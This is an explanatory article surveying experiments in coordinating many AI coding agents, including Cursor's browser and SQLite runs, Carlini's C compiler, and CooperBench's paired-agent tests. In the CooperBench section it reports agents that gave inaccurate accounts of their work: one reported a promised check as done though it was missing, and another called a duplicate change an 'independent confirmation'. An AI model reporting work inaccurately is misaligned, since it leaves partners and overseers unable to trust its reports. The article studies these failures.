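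Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge on a working state, and that this was the case at the time of the announcement. Lin then added a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Other users asked whether agents or people had made the repairs, and the names on the commits did not make this clear. The test by embedding-shapes shows that Cursor published the code without the repair step that Lin later recommended. It does not show that the browser never compiled, because 100 commits are only six minutes of work at the peak rate.

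In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Willison describes building the new snapshot and using it to open Google's home page. The page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In Lin's demonstration a few days later, pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, did not run because an agent had switched it off while others were still building the part that executes it.

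The agents had also used existing libraries, including parts of the browser engine Servo and a page-layout library, for work that Cursor had described as done "from scratch". Lin had not specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Gregory Terzian, a Servo developer, replied to Lin that the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. Terzian's main example was the loop that decides when to redraw a page, which did not follow web standards. Terzian recommended that human experts set the architecture and agents only fill in features.

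Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) examined the browser more systematically. The company rated the code's structure without running it, using a tool it sells. It gave the browser 1.3 stars out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5 percent of systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The browser scored 2.1 stars for architecture because its components depended too closely on one another, even though the workers had been kept apart.

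The amount of code is also a poor measure of what the team achieved. After criticising the project, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent to write a browser in 20,000 lines of Rust, the language the team also used, with no outside Rust libraries. Willison found the result impressive (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). This browser had a smaller scope and a person steered the agent, so the comparison does not show that one agent is as good as hundreds.

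### How much coordination was left

Cursor's project is the strongest practical argument for designing systems so that agents don't need to collaborate. Agents that had to coordinate mostly waited, while hundreds of isolated workers kept working for a week. Lin told Willison that most commits caused no merge conflict, because the planners divided the work so that agents rarely touched the same code at the same time.

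Some evidence from outside Cursor supports planning the division of work in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents with no coordination, agents that receive a warning when their work overlaps, and agents that follow a plan. The plan gives each agent a separate area of the code and sets the order in which to merge the results. Agents with a plan did better than both other groups in the study's scenarios, and agents that received a vague warning did about as well as those that received none.

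The approach also worked on a job whose parts hardly depended on one another. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues describe how Cursor and the chipmaker NVIDIA used the system to speed up 235 small programs for graphics chips. A planner distributed the programs, and a single text file held all the rules for coordination. After three weeks the programs ran 38 percent faster on average than versions optimised by a single agent, and 149 of the 235 had improved. Each program's speed was measured separately, so no worker needed to know what another had found.

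A browser's parts depend on one another, and Cursor's system still involved a lot of coordination. The planners did a large share of it by deciding where one task ended and another began. The repository was also a form of shared state, since every worker started from a copy that contained the others' finished work. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported errors when one agent's change no longer fitted another's. Cursor had also stored the web standards with the code, which gave all agents the same definitions.

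These channels did not cover everything the agents needed to coordinate. One agent needed a working JavaScript engine while other agents were still building one. It added an existing engine, QuickJS, and noted that someone should remove it once the team's own engine was ready. The agent knew about the others' work, even though Lin describes workers as unaware of the larger system. But it had no way to ask them when they would finish or to agree on a temporary solution, so the project ended up with two engines.

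It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from isolating the workers, because Lin's team changed the models and the instructions along with the designs. Lin considers the instructions more important than either the models or the harness. Vague instructions had led agents deep into rarely used browser features. In a later run, the team banned specific libraries and had the agents split the program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken during the split, but by Lin's account it was heading towards a working state within days, and the agents spent far less time waiting for it to compile.

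### The same system on a database

In July 2026 Cursor published *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), which tested this design against a successor. Lin's team gave both systems the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and told them to rebuild the program in Rust without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. The team ran both systems with four combinations of models, under the same time limit, and scored the results on a hidden set of millions of database queries.

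| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries correct after four hours, range across model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The team stopped the old system with Grok 4.5 early because it was going badly. It had made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new system in the same period, and the rate of conflicts was still rising. Planners in the tree had duplicated one another's work, and the program contained three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. So the low number of conflicts in the browser project did not show that the tree would avoid them on other jobs. A database engine may offer fewer separate places than a browser for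 hundreds of agents to work.

Many of the changes in the new system restore coordination. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They record these decisions in shared documents. Code that relies on a decision contains a reference to its document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles their documents, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references. These references are something like the links between hypotheses on Hearsay-II's blackboard.

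Lin also reversed the January judgement about merge conflicts. Workers turned out to be bad at resolving them, and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for both. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only when changes collide, so most work does not pass through it. Locks have also returned in one limited form. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the software blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

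Agents may also change code outside their own task if they leave a comment explaining why. The change causes errors in code that relied on the old version, and an agent that runs into one can read the comment and adapt its own part. The agents also write a shared *Field Guide*, which they keep within a fixed length, to preserve lessons that would otherwise disappear with each agent's context. The harness adds the guide's index to every agent's context at the start.

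All four combinations of models eventually passed every test with the new system. The old system also did well with some models, and it passed every test with Fable 5 as planner, but with more than six times as much code. Because Cursor made many changes together, including a new system for storing the code and several kinds of review, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The models may also have learned parts of SQLite's public source code in training, although this would have helped both systems.

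Cursor's products have since added more contact between agents. *Introducing Projects* (Lindh, September 2026) describes a coordinator that writes no code and directs up to thousands of agents, which add what they learn to shared files. In November the company extended this to teams of people, each with their own coordinator. *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* (Khandelwal) gives the example of an engineer adding reviews to a product page while a designer redesigns it. Their coordinators notice the overlap and contact each other, so the reviews go straight into the new design. Khandelwal gives no figures for how often coordinators catch or miss such overlaps.

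## Agents that choose the same task

In Cursor's database run, planners on different branches of the tree wrote three packages for the same query language. People who cannot see one another's work also duplicate it, but their different training, habits and interests tend to lead them to choose different tasks. Copies of one model lack most of those differences. A language model computes the probabilities of its next step from its context, so two copies with the same context have the same probabilities. If one option is far more likely than the rest, both copies will usually choose it.

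*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choice. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave the name "mvp-game-loop" to their branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). Two agents picked at random had at least a 35 percent chance of having chosen the same name, compared with about 3 percent if there had been 30 equally likely names. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a swarm, a large group of agents without a fixed hierarchy, to work together while each agent made something impressive. Over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.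 Although the agents could message one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate a problem and doesn't say how often its agents made different choices. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models, and found the models' answers much more alike than the people's. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar one model's answers were when it was given the same open-ended request repeatedly. The average similarity was usually above 0.8, on a measure where 1 is a complete match, even with settings that favour unusual words.

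Longer tasks can leave more room for variety. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the analysis 20 times with no memory of its earlier runs. Codex's methods were as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code ran about three times as many statistical models as Codex. The agents' plans were more alike, at least in size. The agents planned between 14 and 21 models in every run, while the human plans ranged from 4 to 21. Agents that share a job usually pick their tasks at the planning stage, before small differences between runs can add up.

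### Nine agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) isolated the effect of giving agents identical context. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could complete six jobs and server B could complete two. All nine agents read the same record, which showed that A was working again after a failure. Each agent chose a server without seeing the others' choices.

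Each agent that chooses A or B completes one job, up to a limit of six jobs at A and two at B. Nine agents can therefore complete the maximum of eight jobs if, for example, seven choose A and two choose B, but only six if they all choose A. Four of the five models in the test sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A. In another test, Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time after the researchers told it that nine agents were competing.

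Random choice would have been better. If each agent independently chooses A with probability *p*, the expected number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40 when *p* = 0.74. Even then, the group completes all eight jobs only about 54 percent of the time, because sometimes too many or too few agents choose A.

The researchers then put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

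| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Both kinds of group used the same set of prompts, distributed differently, and the overall share of requests to A hardly changed. The improvement came from giving agents in the same group different inputs. Whether this works depends on the model, however, since Haiku chose A whatever the number was.

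An agent can also try to predict the others' choices and pick something else, but this works badly among copies, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) found in tests where agents had to divide up targets or stay together. If an agent can't decide between two equally good targets, it will predict that its copy can't either, and that prediction doesn't help it work out which target to leave for the copy. Something outside their shared reasoning has to make them choose differently.

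### Precise assignments

The simplest way to keep agents from choosing the same task is to give each one a different assignment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research feature in which a lead agent assigns work to several workers that search in parallel. At first, the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated current supply chains.

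Anthropic changed the lead's instructions so that each worker receives a goal, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. For the chip shortage, the lead could assign one worker the events of 2021, another current factory capacity, and a third the effects of export rules. The limits matter as much as the goals, because the worker on factory capacity will come across pages about export rules and needs to know that another worker is covering them.

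On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Because the team used far more tokens than the single agent, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work well. Anthropic recommended teams for questions with many independent lines of search, but considered them a poor fit for jobs in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which in 2025 included most programming.

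*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) tested assignments more directly by withholding them. In the paper's system, an Advisor agent reads a summary of all results so far and gives each of three workers a different experiment. One of the system's jobs was to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. In the test, the Advisor still wrote its proposals, but the workers no longer received them.

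In one round the Advisor had proposed three different features, but all three workers added the same one, the decoding of special characters in text, and none improved on the starting score. In each of the other two runs, all three workers also chose the same feature at some point. Without assignments, average progress on libexpat was 84 percent lower from one starting point and 52 percent lower from a later one. On a second job, speeding up a small program for a simulated processor, it was 10 and 46 percent lower. Each average comes from only three runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but progress was lower without assignments in all four comparisons. The Advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens.

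Agents with different tasks can also duplicate work when they have to learn the same things. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes two agents that each learn the same things about a program because the work was split by task rather than by the knowledge it required. A list of finished tasks would not show this duplication, since the agents' changes may not overlap even though both spent much of their time reading the same material.

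### Claims on tasks

If nobody can plan the assignments in advance, agents can pick their own tasks and announce what they have taken. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used this method in February 2026 to have 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the team had no lead and no channel for messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents tried to add the same file, git, the software that manages the repository, accepted the first and forced the second to choose another task. After claiming a task, each agent did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed its file.

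Cursor's agents had failed with locks on a single shared file, but here each task had its own file, so agents working on different tasks never had to wait for each other. The agents' tendency to make similar choices may even have helped, because two agents that choose the same task collide before starting work only if they give it the same name. If they describe it differently, both can claim it.

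A claim on a task is less reliable if it is only a message. Zhang and colleagues also examined a run of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes. In 13 minutes, two agents built the same two features for libexpat. They first added the same feature to the same version and got the same score. Both noticed the overlap and identified the same next feature. One posted a note claiming it to avoid more duplication, but the other had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, so it built the feature too, and the scores tied again.

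Agents that claim tasks also need a record of finished work. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) simulated 32 agents that picked tasks from a shared pool. The agents were simple scripts, not language models.

| Coordination | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.33 |
| Claims only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Claims and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

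Claims alone stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent has finished and released its claim, another can start the same task again. The zero in the last row follows almost directly from the rules, since the scripts always checked the record of finished tasks and skipped whatever was on it. Real agents may forget to check, or may not recognise a finished task under another name. Tests were a good substitute for such a record for Carlini's agents, because when one agent fixed a fault, the test for it passed and the others could see that nothing was left to fix.

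### Sixteen agents and one bug

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, the agents moved on to small existing programs, and each tried to get a different one to compile. Then they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is one enormous program. Every agent hit the same bug and fixed it, and then they overwrote one another's changes. The other 15 agents added nothing because there was only one visible task to claim.

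Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler known to compile the kernel correctly, to split the problem. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, at least one file in that share had exposed a fault, and the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and test again until it had narrowed the fault down. Different agents received different files, so they found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these required a further search through pairs of files.

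The random selection had the same effect on these agents as the different numbers had on the nine agents with two servers, and it also gave each agent a real part of the work. Carlini used the same idea for routine testing. Running every test took too long, so each agent ran a sample of 1 or 10 percent. An agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

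UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* conclude from cases like this one that each worker needs its own failure, component, section of the material or type of check, and that "fix the compiler" is too broad to divide the work. The difficulty is finding such a division. Carlini could do it because a finished compiler for the same language already existed and could compile the other files. A team writing the first compiler for a new language would not have one to use.

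After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. The compiler still relied on GCC for one early step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Even with claims, the agents often rewrote functions that the compiler already contained, so Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge the copies.

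### A forum for finding software flaws

In the experiments of August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could discuss their work. The agents also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which each agent works alone, searching an assigned part of the code.

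With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The pre-assigned agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. These rates are not directly comparable because the two groups searched different code. The pre-assigned agents had to stay within each project's core directories, while the forum group could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. Flaws may be easier to find in the less important parts of a project, where fewer people have looked.

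Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw in the core directories. A rough calculation is consistent with this. The forum group found flaws at a nearly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with its first 6.5 million tokens. If half of those were in the core, it would have found 32 there, compared with 21 for the pre-assigned agents. With one run of each method and numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The calculation also includes tokens that the forum group spent outside the core, so it overstates how many the group used per flaw in the core.

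The forum group found 266 flaws and the pre-assigned agents found 21, with only 12 in common. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the forum group found 254 flaws that the pre-assigned agents missed, while the standard method added only nine that the forum group had missed.

The experiment also does not show how much the forum contributed. Unlike the other group, the forum group could talk, choose where to search and use a larger budget. A third group with the same freedom and budget but no forum would have shown whether discussion kept agents from searching the same places. There is some sign that it did, since the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although all had started with identical instructions. But the agents that built ray tracers and compilers could also communicate. One difference is that a second report of the same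 flaw did not count, whereas the other task did not discourage agents from building a second ray tracer.

### Swarms that built a game

An agent that searches for flaws does not depend on what the others find. To study agents that do depend on one another, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Some swarms were told only to form teams, some were also given a list of the kinds of team to form, and some had a "CEO" agent that handed out the work. How the swarms were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, and their screens were hard to understand.

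The models differed in how they worked together. Anthropic measured this partly through *pull requests*, which are proposals to change the main version of the code. As the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that made it into the main version fell, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

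The second measure, *code sharing*, shows how much agents worked in the same files. For each file an agent worked on, it takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, weighting each by the proportion the agent wrote. Suppose an agent wrote all of one file and a quarter of another, and other agents wrote the rest of the second. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the agent's score is (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25, or 0.15. An agent scores zero if no other agent wrote in the files it worked on.

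Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their pull requests even in large swarms, but their agents hardly shared any files. The typical agent wrote nearly all of every file it worked on, which left few chances for conflict. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while sharing code relatively often. These results do not follow the models' general ability, since Mythos Preview is stronger than Sonnet 5 in other respects.

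Neither measure detects duplicated work. Two agents could each write an inventory system in separate files, merge both without conflict and score zero for sharing. The measures don't capture quality either, as the poor games show. Keeping to separate files, like Cursor's division of the browser, works best when the parts are independent.

### When repetition is useful

The forum group repeated some work on purpose. When one agent reported a flaw, others examined the same code to check it, which made a false report less likely to be counted as a result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, looked for this kind of benefit in 2,124 runs of three coding agents. In half of the runs, the main agent could start helpers as it wished. Teams with helpers used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens on average and did not consistently solve more tasks. Where the helpers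 did improve the result, some had done separate parts of the job, but others had worked on the same part as the main agent, either trying a different solution or checking and correcting its work.

The value of a second check depends on how independent it is. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss only one in a hundred, while two who overlook exactly the same errors will still miss one in ten. Copies of one model are somewhere between the two. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that outputs became more alike on average as the number of agents grew, and that agents with varied roles did better than agents with similar ones.

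Developers can make a copy more independent by changing what it reads. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns* recommends giving a reviewer the finished change without the conversation in which another agent produced it. An agent that reviews its own work still has its earlier reasoning in its context, so it will probably agree with itself. A fresh copy starts from the code alone, but it still has any weaknesses from the model's training. A reviewer that runs a test or consults a different source gets evidence the first agent didn't have.

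The duplicated features in the CORAL run did not meet this standard. The second agent recorded its first duplicate as an "independent confirmation", but it had started from the same code and written almost the same change. Automatic scoring had also already shown that the feature helped. In a different CORAL run, on a compiler for the language Lua, repetition helped once. The team had switched to a better version of the program that lacked a feature from an older one. An agent reading old notes noticed this and rebuilt the feature, raising the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two more agents then restored the same feature in their own copies without improving the best score further.

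## Two coding agents adding features to the same program

Agents with different assignments may still have to change the same few lines of code. CooperBench, a test published in January 2026 by Khatua and colleagues at Stanford University and the software company SAP, consists of 652 such cases. It is built on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add one feature without seeing the other's assignment.

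The features are small, with the researchers' own solution for each one changing 52 lines on average, usually in a single file. The researchers also wrote solutions that contain all the features in a group, which proves that the features are compatible. But in 77 percent of the tasks, the separate solutions for the two features conflict.

The agents work on separate copies of the code and cannot open each other's files, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both sets. Superficial conflicts don't count against the pair. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce a working program, the software tries keeping both agents' versions of the contested lines, and then uses a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts.

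### Two agents did worse than one

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to one agent. The table shows the share of tasks that passed.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

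The best pairs succeeded about a quarter of the time, a little more than half as often as a single agent. The single agent also had to get both features right, so that requirement does not explain the gap. The models date from 2025, so the absolute success rates are now of historical interest.

A lack of coding skill does not explain these failures either. In the version of their paper for the October 2026 COLM conference, Khatua and colleagues looked separately at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these when working in pairs. Under the same constraints, human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks while agents solved three, so people can do this work without seeing each other's code.

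The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that harder coding leaves an agent less effort for coordination. The smaller gap on the hardest tasks also has a simpler explanation. The researchers measured difficulty by how often single agents failed, so single agents almost never succeeded on those tasks and pairs could not do much worse.

Larger teams did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If every extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall was inevitable, because more features had to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the result for pairs, three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four agents 47 percent. The measured fall is steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with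 each other's work. But the tasks came from only three groups of features and were much easier than the rest of the benchmark.

### Agreeing where to edit

Exchanging messages reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20 percent of the tasks when they could exchange messages and 14 percent when they could not. Once the software had tried its other ways of merging, the pass rate was 28 percent with or without messages, although the agents used up to a fifth of their steps on them.

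Some kinds of message were associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, 29.4 percent of the pairs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. This difference held in seven of eight difficulty bands, so early planning on easy tasks doesn't fully explain it. Conversations without a conflict had about two plans for every question, while the others had 1.3. They also mentioned line numbers more often (32.6 times against 22.5) and file paths slightly more often (13.1 against 10.0). These correlations don't prove that the messages prevented the conflicts. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents may ask more questions because the work is already going wrong.

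Plans, line numbers and file paths help agents agree *where* each will edit. The merged program also depends on *what* the code should do, and agents often left that out. One pair was working on Jinja, a library for filling in templates. They were extending a function that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. The first agent was adding an option called "case_sensitive", which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities and was supposed to be off by default. The second agent was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same short list at the top of the function, where two separate edits would conflict.

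The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. To be safe, the second agent put both options into its own version of the code. It then reported that "case_sensitive" was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one more message giving the exact default and asking the partner to copy it would have prevented this.

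The instructions Khatua and colleagues gave the agents may have contributed to such failures. The researchers told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to give each other exact file paths and line ranges, but did not ask them to agree on names, defaults or behaviour. They had added these rules after earlier agents sent vague messages, and they conclude that better prompts bring only marginal gains. That conclusion is less certain for prompts that ask agents to discuss what the code should do.

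### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed conversations by hand and grouped the causes under three headings:

- *Expectation* (42 percent): one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if this work did not exist.
- *Commitment* (32 percent): an agent did not do what it had promised.
- *Communication* (26 percent): the agents failed to pass on information or left a question unanswered. In one case, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got a reply.

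These shares stand for 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 conversations, so the order of the last two could easily be due to chance. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of what went wrong.

One exchange shows how a clear message can fail. Two agents were adding text patterns to the same file. Agent A's pattern for GUIDs, a kind of identification code, included the curly braces around them. A warned B in capital letters that copying this pattern into B's version would cause a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. The merged program kept B's copy, which lacked the braces, and the tests for A's feature failed.

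Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) treats this as a social failure, since a human colleague would be insulted to have a warning ignored and the code overwritten. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, argues in the article that models have not learned to use language for social action. But B's plan also had a technical reason. Git accepts the same addition from two sides without a conflict, so copying a partner's code works if the copy is exact. Here and in the Jinja case the copy was not exact, and the copying agent could not check it against the original because it could not open its partner's workspace.

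### Promises that a partner can check

Broken promises are also hard to catch because each agent sees only its own copy of the code. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in the function, and later reported it as done. After the merge, the check was missing. The partner had relied on the report because it had no other evidence. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this harder, because models learn to look for evidence before they accept a claim, and an agent's own copy contains no evidence of its partner's work.

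The proposed remedy is the *checkable commitment*, a promise exact enough to test. "I'll handle the constructor" is too vague. An agent can instead paste the first line of the function as it will appear in the finished program, with every option and default, and name the line after which the partner should insert code. The partner can't see the file to verify this claim, but can write code that fits it, and anyone can later compare the claim with the merged file.

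Successful pairs sometimes divided the file by exact line ranges, or both confirmed who would do what, without being told to. In some negotiations, one agent offered two complete plans, each stating what both agents would do, so the other only had to choose. Such exchanges were rare.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) measured how much an exact message can help. Its opening example is an online price list. One agent adds a cache, which stores recent answers so the program doesn't have to look them up again, and makes the existing update function clear the cache whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a way to update many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict, but the merged program keeps showing old prices because the new update never clears the cache.

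The experiment used 12 helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites. A script renamed each helper, added a required input or changed the type of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. After the two changes were merged, 105 of 108 runs failed. When the model received a short, accurate description of the script's change before writing its code, 89 of 108 runs worked.

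The high failure rate largely follows from the design, since code written for the old helper can hardly work with the new one. The result with the message is more informative, but the researchers generated the message from a template after the change was complete. An agent still working on a change would have to describe code it might revise, which Xia and colleagues did not test. They also looked for the problem in 417 pairs of real changes to Django and found it in only one of 834 runs. Human reviewers had already approved those changes and may have removed any incompatibilities. Neither result therefore shows how often unreviewed agents break each other's code.

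### A lead who merges the work

In May 2026, the CooperBench team ran the tasks again with GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex. This time the pair could share code through git as well as send messages. The team also tested a two-agent setup with a lead and a member. Each built one feature, and they shared a task list, a scratchpad for notes and a message protocol with fixed forms for requests and replies. The lead then merged the member's work into its own.

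| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair sharing code | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Team with a lead | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| Same team without the message protocol | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

The team was the first arrangement of two agents to beat one agent on this benchmark's full set of tasks, by about five points, but it was also the slowest. The member typically finished after 2 minutes and 12 seconds. The lead then took the same amount of time again to bring in the member's changes, rerun the tests and get every item on the task list marked as done. This extra phase was 14 seconds shorter without the protocol, because the lead spent fewer steps reminding the member about the list.

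Neither agent in the pair was responsible for the combined program. In 56 percent of the pair's tasks, the two versions conflicted, and the evaluation then used only the first agent's code, which lacked the second feature. In another 32 percent, the versions were identical because the agents had copied each other's work through git, often losing one of the features. The team's versions conflicted even more often, in 79 percent of tasks, but this did less harm because the lead's version was meant to contain both features.

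The team usually failed because of a broken merge. In 87 percent of its failures, no test ran because the changes could not be applied to the library or stopped it from loading. CooperBench calls the lead a single point of failure. This lead served only one other agent, so the results do not show that such a lead would work for a large team. Cursor removed its integrator because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

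### What fifty tasks can show

CooperBench also removed parts of the team's equipment one at a time, on a subset of 50 tasks.

| Part removed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 31 of 50 |
| Scratchpad | 15 of 46 |
| Task list | 20 of 48 |
| Message protocol | 35 of 50 |

With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is seven percentage points for each result and about ten for the difference between two results. Removing the shared scratchpad lowered the success rate by 29 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. Removing the task list lowered it by 20 points, about two standard errors, so the list's benefit is likely but less certain. Removing the protocol that set forms for messages raised the rate by eight points, which is within the range of chance. On the full set, the gain was only one point.

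A follow-up later that month, also by CooperBench (2026), gives more reasons for caution. On the 50-task subset, the pair sharing code passed 56 percent of the tasks and the single agent passed 51 percent, whereas the single agent did better on the full set. One arrangement, run twice without changes, passed 58 percent of the tasks the first time and 50 percent the second.

That arrangement used a different agent program, mini-swe-agent, with the same model. The single agent passed 28 of 50 tasks and the team passed 29, so the team's advantage may depend on the program. The full run with Codex is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the gap between the team and one agent is about two standard errors, and the 652 tasks are combinations of only 199 features, so they are not independent tests. Token use wasn't recorded for Codex, so we don't know how many more tokens the team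 used than the single agent.

One difference in the follow-up is large enough to be credible despite these doubts. Pairs that could share code through git passed 28 of 50 tasks (56 percent), compared with 13 of 48 (27 percent) for pairs that could not. GPT-5.5 in separate workspaces did no better than GPT-5 had done on the full set, although the two tests are not strictly comparable. Access to the partner's code, which an agent can check for itself, seems to have helped more than using the newer model.

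Access did not remove disagreements about what the code should do. In one run of the team with mini-swe-agent, 40 of 50 tasks merged without a conflict, but 22 of those still failed. In some cases, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. CooperBench tried a program that checked for problems by test-merging the files while the agents worked, but it could not detect these failures, which only running the tests would have exposed.

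### Taking turns, with a test to keep passing

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (June 2026) turns the checkable commitment from a promise in words into a test that either agent can run. The agents take turns. The first builds its feature and adds a small test for it. The second starts from the first agent's code and has to keep that test passing while it adds its own feature.

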